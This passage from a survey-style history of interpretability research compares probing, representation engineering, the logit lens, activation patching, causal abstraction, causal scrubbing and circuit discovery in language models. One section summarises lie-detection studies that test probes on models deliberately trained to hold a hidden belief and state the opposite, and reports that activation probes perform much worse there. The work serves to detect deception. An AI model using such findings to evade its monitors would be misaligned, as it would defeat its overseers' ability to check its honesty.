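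The objection to the name is weaker, because Burns and colleagues openly call the result of their method a probe. Casper's preference for "self-supervised" seems fair, because the researchers don't label which statement in a pair is true, but they build the pairs and know that the two statements have opposite truth values.

CCS, introduced by Burns and colleagues, is a new way to train an old kind of classifier. It uses the same classifier as the linear probe of 2016 but trains it on the logical relation between a statement and its negation. Belinkov's review covers several ways to probe with little or no supervision, such as clustering activations or reading linguistic structure from attention weights, but none of them trains a probe on that relation.

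Later critics focused on that new part. The loss does not refer to truth, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any yes-or-no property should be consistent in the same way. For example, a probe could prefer the "Yes" version whenever the question mentions an animal and the "No" version otherwise. If the activations allow such a probe, its loss is 0 even though its answers have nothing to do with truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method relies on an assumption to prevent this. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final word, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth. A 2023 critique had already shown that that difference may be something else.

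CCS is also unstable. *Contrastive Eigenproblems* found that its training doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS reached 67% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 53% on the Alpaca benchmark. A newer unsupervised method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. The CCS figures are favourable because they use the best layer and the better of the two labellings.

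Familiarity with the probing literature probably would not have prevented these problems. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks catch probes that memorise labels, but CCS uses no labels. The warning that a model may not use the information a probe finds does apply. Burns and colleagues asked in what sense their direction represented truth, and answered mainly by showing that it transferred between datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. Amnesic probing would have tested whether the model's answers changed once the direction was removed. Belinkov's point about choosing properties in advance also applies to CCS, which still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

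### Representation engineering and steering vectors

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes an "emerging area" of research that draws on cognitive neuroscience and can help with honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking in AI systems. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the work into two steps. In representation reading, researchers give the model pairs of inputs that differ in some concept, such as honesty, and use the differences between the activations to find how the model represents that concept. In representation control, they change the activations to push the model's output toward or away from the concept.

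This is the paper that Belinkov accused of ignoring five years of work, and both steps have clear precedents.

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept became popular in NLP with the word vectors of 2013. In the standard example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this arithmetic in today's steering vectors. They also recall that the enthusiasm ended after critics noticed that some interesting properties of the vectors were unrelated to the behavior of systems that used them, and that a word's frequency shaped its vector more than its meaning did.

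Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To find a direction for "striped", they collected an image classifier's activations for striped pictures and for random ones, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. They used the gradient to calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra", and reported the share of zebra pictures for which it did. They repeated the procedure with many random sets of pictures to rule out concepts that did no better than chance. The method is a linear probe with an added step that connects the probe to the model's output.

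Researchers had also changed models' behaviour by adjusting their activations. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues presented a probe that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, and used its gradient to adjust a language model's activations as the model ran. The adjustment improved the model's performance on examples designed to test agreement and made little difference to its general performance. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues used the term "steering vectors" for vectors that made a language model produce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They found these vectors by optimisation, one sentence at a time, and showed that adding and subtracting them could change a sentence's sentiment.

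| Work | How it finds a direction | What it does with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2018 | Linear classifier on examples of a concept | Measures how sensitive the output is to it |
| Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018 | Gradient of a trained probe | Adjusts activations to improve agreement |
| Elazar and colleagues, 2020 | Repeated linear probes | Removes it and watches the predictions |
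| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | Optimisation for a target sentence | Adds it to produce the sentence |
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Consistency between a statement and its negation | Classifies statements as true or false |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Differences between contrasting inputs | Reads the concept and steers the output |

The table supports Belinkov on which methods came first. Even the use of contrasting inputs had a recent precedent, this one from AI safety research. Burns and colleagues had tried a shortcut in which they subtracted the activations in each pair and took the direction along which the differences varied most. It was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS. Zou and colleagues mostly added scope. They applied reading and control together to concepts that matter for safety, and presented them as one programme that others could take up.

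The new name separated the work from related methods. The 2025 survey lists probing among the older approaches and says that representation engineering "takes a different approach", since it studies activity across a whole population of neurons instead of taking the network apart into individual units. That distinguishes it from circuit analysis but not from linear probing, because a linear probe's θ gives a weight to every activation in the layer. A reader who relied on the survey's description could easily conclude that the warnings about probes didn't apply to representation engineering.

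One of those warnings applies less to representation engineering than to ordinary probes. If changing the activations along a direction changes the output, the direction has some causal effect, which is the kind of evidence Belinkov had asked for. But steering shows how a model responds when researchers push its activations along a direction. To find out whether the model normally depends on that direction, they have to remove it, as Elazar and colleagues did.

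Belinkov's complaint is only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because Zou and colleagues call their approach "top-down" and the survey presents it as an alternative to mechanistic work. Both groups have strong ties to AI safety, and the complaint may be better evidence about that community's reading habits than about mechanistic interpretability.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer through the model's own output step, is also a probe, though an unusual one. The output step multiplies activations by a matrix, often written W, with one row for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. For an earlier layer l, after the model's usual rescaling, the lens therefore computes

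softmax(Wh_l)

This is the formula for a linear probe with W in place of A and no b. The property it predicts is the next word. Nobody trains the probe, so it can't memorise anything for a control task to detect.

Probes without trained parameters weren't new. In 2018 and 2019, several NLP studies inferred grammatical structure directly from attention weights, and Belinkov's review recommends such methods because they avoid the question of what the probe has learned. But reusing the model's own output layer is a more specific idea, and the forums have a good claim to having had it first. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the logit lens as an example of probes that follow the model's own processing, and the academic paper they cite for that principle dates from 2022, two years after the LessWrong post.

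The logit lens can miss information that a trained probe could find, because an earlier layer may hold information about the next word in a form that the output layer can't read. The tuned lens, a later variant, reduces this problem by learning a separate transformation for each layer, but this brings back a trained component. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that critics have raised the same causal objection to the logit lens as to earlier probes.

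### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers who probe model representations still use the older controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task like Hewitt and Liang's for its part-of-speech data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run.

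Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To test for this, the researchers trained two sets of control probes. One set was trained with a single random label for all activations from the same position, and the other with the true labels shuffled among those activations. All 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

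The mechanistic community's reference works now also cover the older literature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, has sections on control tasks and selectivity, probe complexity and amnesic probing. Its authors include Yanai Elazar and Naomi Saphra, so some of the people who wrote the older work also brought it into the mechanistic literature.

Safety researchers want to use probes for a different purpose, detecting lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) lists auditing, monitoring and investigating past behaviour as possible uses for a reliable detector. Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds matters less for monitoring, because a direction the model doesn't use would still be useful if it reliably correlated with lying. The greater danger is that the probe has learned to detect only one kind of lie, which a control task with random labels can't reveal.

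Researchers therefore test detectors on lies they weren't trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of four openly available models. The training examples are wrong answers a model gave when instructed to deceive, on questions it otherwise gets right. The researchers then score each probe on other kinds of lie from the same benchmark to see whether it detects lying in general.

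Cooney's test is harder. He compared four detectors, two of them probes on activations, first on 31 models instructed to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite, after checking the models' written reasoning to see that they held the belief. Both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the model's output probabilities. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney warns that his way of checking the beliefs favoured it. In 2022 Burns and colleagues said they knew of no way to test their method on models that actively lie, and suggested such a test as a good next step.

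## Activation patching, causal mediation and causal scrubbing

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see what happens to the output. Amnesic probing and steering vectors change a model's activations along a direction found in advance, but activation patching needs no such direction. The method is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, and researchers have published it and its close variants under several other names.

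### One patch, step by step

Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The natural next word is "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, call completing such sentences one of the most studied tasks in the field, since even small language models do it well. Suppose researchers want to know which attention heads carry the information that John is the giver. They run the model three times:

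- In the clean run, the model reads the sentence and the researchers store its activations.
- In the corrupted run, the model reads a version in which Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is now "John".
- In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted version again, but the researchers overwrite one head's activation with the one they stored from the clean run. Everything after that head runs as usual on the new value.

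To measure the result, they compare the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. Take some invented numbers. In the clean run the logit for "Mary" is 3 points higher than the logit for "John", so the logit difference is 3. In the corrupted run it is −2. Patching head A brings it to 1, and patching head B brings it to −1.9. The usual score is

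(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Head A scores (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, and head B scores 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating this for every head, over many sentences, gives a map of where the model handles the information.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much the output worsens. The two directions can give different results. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one may recover the answer, while corrupting only one may have no effect.

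### Causal mediation analysis

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in the spring of 2020, within weeks of the first Circuits article. They took the method from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Their introductory example is a drug that acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a neural network, the input corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and a neuron or an attention head to the aspirin.

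Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To get the indirect effect of one component, they gave the model the "nurse" prompt but set the component to the value it would have had for "man". To get the direct effect, they gave the model the "man" prompt but kept the component at its value for "nurse".

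The indirect effect comes from a patched run, with "man" as the clean sentence and "nurse" as the corrupted one. Write y for the ratio of "he" to "she". For a single sentence, dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives

(y_patched / y_nurse − 1) / (y_man / y_nurse − 1) = (y_patched − y_nurse) / (y_man − y_nurse)

This is the activation patching score, except that it uses a ratio of probabilities instead of a logit difference. The logit difference between two words is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

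The choice between the logit and ratio scales still matters in practice. In the nurse example, the logit difference between "he" and "she" goes from about −2.0 to 2.6. A component that made the two words equally likely would score 0.43 on the logit scale but only 0.07 on the ratio scale, which gives large ratios much more weight than small ones. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference, following a 2024 paper by Zhang and Nanda that recommended it on empirical grounds. Mechanistic researchers therefore improved the measurement in an experiment that already existed.

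Vig and colleagues tested individual neurons on 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. They tested attention heads on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them together, and the first six heads their selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated in this way in a copy of the model with random weights. The heads also acted mostly independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.

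Vig and colleagues used Judea Pearl's 2001 definitions of direct and indirect effects for their mediation analysis, and presented only its application to deep language models as new. They also pointed out that the method is better suited to neural networks than to patients, because researchers can run the same model on the same sentence under any intervention they like. Nobody can know how a patient who took one drug would have fared on another.

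### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts developed a similar experiment at the same time, but to find out whether a network follows a particular algorithm.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies how the language model BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. Dancing implies moving, but "not" reverses the implication, so not moving implies not dancing. A short algorithm captures this by finding the relation between the two words that differ, then reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

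They began with probes and used Hewitt and Liang's control task to check them. The probes could read the relation between the words at almost all of the 36 places they examined in the network, so they couldn't tell from this where BERT used it. They therefore ran BERT on one example and replaced the activation at one place with the activation from another example, which they called an interchange intervention. If BERT follows the algorithm and stores the relation there, the swap should reverse its answer when the two examples have opposite relations and leave it unchanged when they have the same one.

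They made about 7 million swaps at the most promising place, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted for every pair within four subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected BERT at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸. The subsets cover only a small part of the data, so the paper claims only a partial match. They lacked the computing power to test the other 35 places as thoroughly.

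Geiger and colleagues cited Vig and colleagues, although both papers date from April 2020. Vig and colleagues used swaps to measure how much of a known effect passes through a component. Geiger and colleagues instead predicted how each swap would affect the answer, so the results could refute their account of the computation.

### Causal tracing and later names

Many mechanistic researchers learned the technique from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. They called their version of the technique causal tracing. It uses three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle", so the model loses information about the subject. In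 the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state, for one word at one layer, to its clean value.

They averaged their results across 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one state in layer 15, at the last word fragment of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. That would be a score of about 0.47. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each word separately. Guided by these results, they then changed weights in one of these layers to alter a stored fact.

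Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda's 2022 guide for newcomers to the field credits activation patching to the ROME paper. In a footnote, they name Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues as the first to apply the technique to neural networks. The ROME paper itself acknowledges the earlier work. Meng and colleagues describe their experiment as causal mediation analysis and cite Pearl as well as Vig and colleagues. Belinkov co-wrote both the ROME paper and the paper by Vig and colleagues.

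Meng and colleagues' use of noise in causal tracing was a change, but probably not an improvement. Several researchers have argued for taking activations from another real input instead, because every component then has a value it could actually produce. Causal tracing restores a real state, but the rest of the network is processing noise that no real word would create.

They also tried a variant that follows particular routes through the network, freezing the outputs of the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values so that a restored state could affect the answer only by other routes. They credited Pearl with the idea of path-specific effects. Path patching narrows the approach to single connections. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues.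 To find how much head A affects the output through head B, researchers first patch A, hold every other component before B at its old value, and record B's new activation. In a second run they insert only that activation of B, so any change in the output must have come from A through B.

Another name, resampling ablation, comes from causal scrubbing. Researchers use it for replacing an activation with one from a different input, usually to remove information they think the model doesn't need. An interchange intervention is the same operation on the network, although its name suggests a transplant rather than removal.

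| Name | Work | Source of the inserted activation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | The same sentence with a word changed | How much of the effect passes through this component? |
| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Another example in the dataset | Does the answer change as an algorithm predicts? |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | The clean run, inserted into a noisy one | Does this state restore the fact? |
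| Path patching | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | A second run that isolates one connection | How much passes between these two components? |
| Resampling ablation | Chan and colleagues, 2022 | Another input that should make no difference | Does the behaviour survive? |

Mueller and colleagues try to standardize the vocabulary. They use "activation patching" as the broad term, which also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise, and reserve "resampling ablation" and "interchange intervention" for replacing activations with those from other inputs. In their usage, the term that mechanistic researchers made popular is the least specific of the three. Zhang and colleagues instead classify methods by technique, and put causal tracing, path patching and the work of Vig and colleagues in one category, direct perturbation of components. They put occlusion, a 2014 method that covers parts of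 an image with grey squares, in the same category for input features.

### Testing a hypothesis with causal abstraction

Patching one activation shows that a component matters, but a mechanistic explanation should also state what the network computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) drew on the theory of causality to turn their earlier swaps into a general test of such explanations. They illustrate the test with a network that outputs the sum of three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at location L₁, stores z at location L₂, and then adds the two stored values.

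Researchers write this hypothesis as a small causal model, find places in the network that might correspond to its variables, and make matching changes to the model and the network. Suppose the network is processing (1, 2, 3) and outputs 6. They replace the activation at L₁ with the one from (4, 5, 6). If L₁ holds x + y, its value changes from 3 to 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. With ten possible values for each digit, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of inputs. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair, and for the corresponding swaps at L₂, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it responds to interventions in the same way.

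Real networks rarely match a hypothesis exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to an LSTM, using sentence pairs with several quantifiers and negations. BERT reached 88% accuracy on the task and partly matched the structure of the algorithm that generated the labels. The LSTM reached 46% and showed no such structure.

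The method depends on a good initial guess about how the model corresponds to the network. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the Stanford AI Lab's overview of this research, acknowledges that testing the wrong correspondence can miss structure that is there. Geiger's group also turned the test into a training method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes training a network until its internal structure realises a causal model chosen in advance.

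### Testing the same hypothesis with causal scrubbing

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced another test in *Causal Scrubbing*, published on the alignment forums. The method treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can replace without changing the model's behaviour. They make all the replacements the explanation permits and check whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

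The adding network returns 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). If L₁ matters only because it holds x + y, researchers should be able to replace its activation with the one from any other input where x + y is 3, such as (2, 1, 9). Likewise, they should be able to replace the activation at L₂ with the one from any input where z is 3, such as (8, 8, 3). Activations in parts the hypothesis leaves out can come from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still return 6 when researchers make all these replacements together. They repeat this over many inputs and measure how much of the network's original performance remains.

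Both tests accept the hypothesis if the network works as described, and both reject it if L₁ holds only x while y reaches the output by some other route. Under causal abstraction, swapping in L₁ from (4, 5, 6) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, but the hypothesis predicts 12. Under causal scrubbing, L₁ supplies x = 2 from the input (2, 1, 9) and the route the hypothesis leaves out supplies a random y, so the answer is usually wrong.

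Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing disagree when the hypothesis has the wrong formula. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network multiplies x + y by z at the last step, when it actually adds z. Causal abstraction rejects this hypothesis, because it predicts 9 × 3 = 27 after the swap and the network outputs 12. Causal scrubbing accepts it. Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to decide which inputs count as equivalent at each place, and these are the same whether the last step is addition or multiplication. It never compares the network's output with the hypothesis's prediction. In this simple case, checking the hypothesis on ordinary inputs would immediately reveal the error, since it predicts 9 for (1, 2, 3) and the network outputs 6.

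The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose L₁ holds both x and x + y, and two later parts of the network read it. Part P outputs (x + y) + x, part Q outputs x, and the network's answer is P − Q + z. For (1, 2, 3) this gives 4 − 1 + 3 = 6, because the extra x cancels. Swapping in L₁ from (4, 5, 6) gives 13 − 4 + 3 = 12, as predicted, so the hypothesis passes a causal abstraction test of L₁ and L₂. But if the hypothesis lists P and Q separately, causal scrubbing draws a separate replacement L₁ for each. P might receive L₁ from (2, 1, 9) and output 5, while Q receives it from (0, 3, 5) and outputs 0. The answer is then 5 − 0 + 3 = 8 instead of 6, and the hypothesis fails.

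In that last case, the better verdict depends on the claim. L₁ acts as x + y for the network as a whole, but P and Q each use more than that sum. Causal scrubbing is stricter about information the hypothesis overlooks, and it specifies which replacements to make, while causal abstraction is stricter about what the network does with the information.

### The missing citation

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described causal scrubbing as an algorithm for quantitatively evaluating hypotheses about the information in every part of a model. They also wrote that there had not been much work on how well an interpretation explains a phenomenon, which was odd because Geiger's group had already published a test of exactly this kind.

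The commenter who raised this overlap under Casper's post pointed to five papers from 2020 to 2022. One of the developers replied that this work was "importantly different", admitted that they "forgot to cite it", and hoped that a forthcoming paper would fix the omission.

The worked examples above support the claim that the tests differ, since they use different replacements and can give opposite results. But both evaluate a high-level explanation of a network by replacing activations with ones from other inputs. Geiger and colleagues were doing that in 2020, so the general approach was not new. Because the developers knew the earlier work, the omission mostly harmed forum readers who could have learned from the post that a published theory of such tests existed.

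Researchers in the same community soon addressed this gap. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023) compared the two tests with a third and found that each method accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. Garriga-Alonso had worked on causal scrubbing, and Geiger and Chan both gave feedback on the post.

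### Causal abstraction as a theory of the field

Geiger's group meanwhile generalized causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) argued that several existing methods are special cases of it, including causal mediation analysis, circuit-based explanations, LIME, and the repeated removal of directions used in amnesic probing. The group, whose researchers had begun in NLP interpretability, later retitled the work and published it in a journal as *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025).

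The theory also covers the later variants. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the preprint of the journal article, defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the inserted value can itself come from an earlier swap. Path patching fits this description, since it inserts the activation that B produced after a patch to A. Another extension, the distributed interchange intervention, handles variables that a network spreads across many neurons. Researchers transform the activations into new coordinates, swap only the coordinates that carry the variable, and transform the result back.

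In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Aaron Mueller and colleagues proposed causal mediation analysis as the common framework instead. They argued that most interpretability studies rely on ad hoc evaluations and lack a shared theoretical foundation, and that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining their causal units. The choice of unit can change the result. In the 2020 study of gender bias, for example, the attention heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, while the neurons with the largest effects were in the word vectors and the first layer.

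More recent work uses these ideas without much concern for which community they came from. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines a mechanistic hypothesis as a claim of causal abstraction and scores it by interchange intervention accuracy. A benchmark by Mueller, Geiger, Belinkov, Wiegreffe and others has two tracks. In the first, a method must find a subset of components such that patching everything else barely changes the model's predictions, which is close to the idea behind causal scrubbing. In the second, it must find where the model represents a variable from a causal model, so that changing the activations there has the same effect as changing the variable, as causal abstraction requires.

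## Ablation, pruning and circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that remains after researchers remove everything a particular behaviour doesn't need. The search for circuits therefore closely resembles pruning, which engineers have used since the 1980s to make networks smaller, and ablation, which NLP researchers were already using in 2019 to learn what parts of transformers did.

### Pruning and erasure before transformers

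In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage*, a method for shrinking a trained network. They estimated how much deleting each weight would raise the network's error, called this estimate the weight's saliency, and deleted the weights with the lowest saliency. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that some early pruning researchers also hoped smaller networks would be easier to interpret, but that little came of this.

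In 2016, to explain language networks, Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky erased input words, hidden units or single dimensions of a word vector and measured how much the network's probability for the correct answer fell.

### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied an English-to-French translation model with 16 attention heads per layer and a version of BERT with 12. They multiplied each head's output by a mask, set the mask to 0 for one head at a time, and measured performance. In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those 8, it improved the translations.

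They also removed every head but the best one from a layer. This did not make BERT significantly worse, whichever layer they chose. The translation model also worked with one head in most layers, but not in one layer that links the French output to the English input. Leaving a single head there lowered the model's score on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

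Removing heads one at a time doesn't show how many a model can lose at once, so Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads with a gradient-based score and removed them in order, lowest score first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable harm, but removing more made performance fall sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also asked what the important heads do. They called a head positional if, at least 90% of the time, it attended most to a word at one fixed distance, such as the previous word. They called it syntactic if it found words in some grammatical relation clearly more often than a guess based on the usual distance between such words. In an English-to-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the guess. A head in the first layer attended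 to the rarest words in the sentence.

To find out whether the remaining heads did something useful but harder to describe, they gave each of the model's 48 encoder heads a gate that could close, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Training closed 38 gates and lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15, and heads with clear positional or syntactic roles were the last to be removed. But the encoder kept learning while the gates closed, so the surviving heads may have learned to do what the removed heads had done. The result therefore shows that a model can translate well with ten encoder heads, but not that the original model used only ten.

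Researchers still cite both studies as evidence that many heads are redundant. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites them for this and also describes newer "causal attribution" methods that learn gates over heads, much as Voita and colleagues did.

Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush adapted this kind of pruning to probing in 2021. They learned a mask that sets some of a network's weights to zero and keeps the rest unchanged, so that a linear probe can still predict a linguistic property from the network's activations. Training balances the probe's accuracy against the number of weights kept. This method, called subnetwork probing, builds on a 2018 technique for pruning individual weights, as do the gates of Voita and colleagues.

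By 2021, researchers had published work that ablated transformer components, described what individual heads attend to, and searched automatically for small subnetworks. Mechanistic researchers cited some of this work. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Anthropic's paper on pairs of cooperating heads, cites the study by Voita and colleagues.

### The indirect-object circuit

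Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. The behaviour, the same one as in the patching example, was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56.

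They started from the output and worked backward, using path patching to measure how much each head affected a chosen later part of the model:

- Three heads, which they named name movers, directly raise the logit for "Mary". They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Calculations from the weights of these heads supported the claim about copying.
- Four earlier heads make the name movers avoid "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. When they patched the influence of these four heads, the name movers attended more to "John".
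- The S-inhibition heads depend on still earlier heads that detect that "John" has appeared before. Two of these attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John".

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some of the heads lower the logits of the names they copy, which works against the correct answer.

The masking method used by Michel and colleagues can show that a head matters, and the analysis by Voita and colleagues can also show which words it attends to. Wang and colleagues also explain what a head passes on, which later heads receive it, and how those heads use it. For instance, they built sentences in which the repeated name and its position pointed to different answers, and found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both kinds of information, but that position has the greater effect on the name movers.

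Tracing these connections also revealed a weakness of simple ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally don't move the name to the output took over. Someone who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues called the replacement heads "backup name movers" and cited Michel and colleagues for the earlier evidence of redundancy.

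Saphra and Wiegreffe think circuit research has largely the same goal as older NLP studies that linked behaviours to neurons and other small components. They are right about the search for important components, but explaining how 26 heads pass information to one another goes further than the head studies of 2019.

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the circuit, including tests of faithfulness and minimality. For faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone still reached 87% of the model's logit difference. For minimality, they removed certain heads from the circuit and then measured the effect of removing one more. They did this for every head in the circuit, and each changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

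The third test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the whole model behave alike after researchers remove the same heads from both. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out parts of the network that can do the same work.

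The explanation also helped them predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that has not been repeated, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also left the feed-forward layers mostly unexplained, although the model fails at the task without the ones after the first layer.

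### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit through a long series of experiments by hand. Conmy and colleagues, who included one of the researchers on that study, developed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate much of this work. A person still has to choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, write similar "corrupted" prompts that don't, and decide which components to treat as units. ACDC then does the following:

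1. It starts with the whole network, drawn as a graph whose connections link components. Its measure of error is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the reduced network gives the same output probabilities as the full one and grows as they diverge.
2. It begins at the output and examines the connections into it, one at a time. To test a connection, it replaces the activation that passes along it with the one from the corrupted prompt.
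3. If the error rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps the connection.
4. It moves back through the earlier components and repeats the test until it reaches the input.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05. Removing one connection raises the error from 0 to 0.01, so ACDC drops it. Removing another would raise the error from 0.01 to 0.20, so ACDC keeps it. A larger threshold gives a smaller circuit.

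If two connections carry the same information, ACDC may drop whichever it tests first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which changing the testing order affected the result.

On the indirect-object task, one run of ACDC found nine heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Another task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On that task, ACDC chose 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had identified all 68, and ACDC found all five types of component in their circuit.

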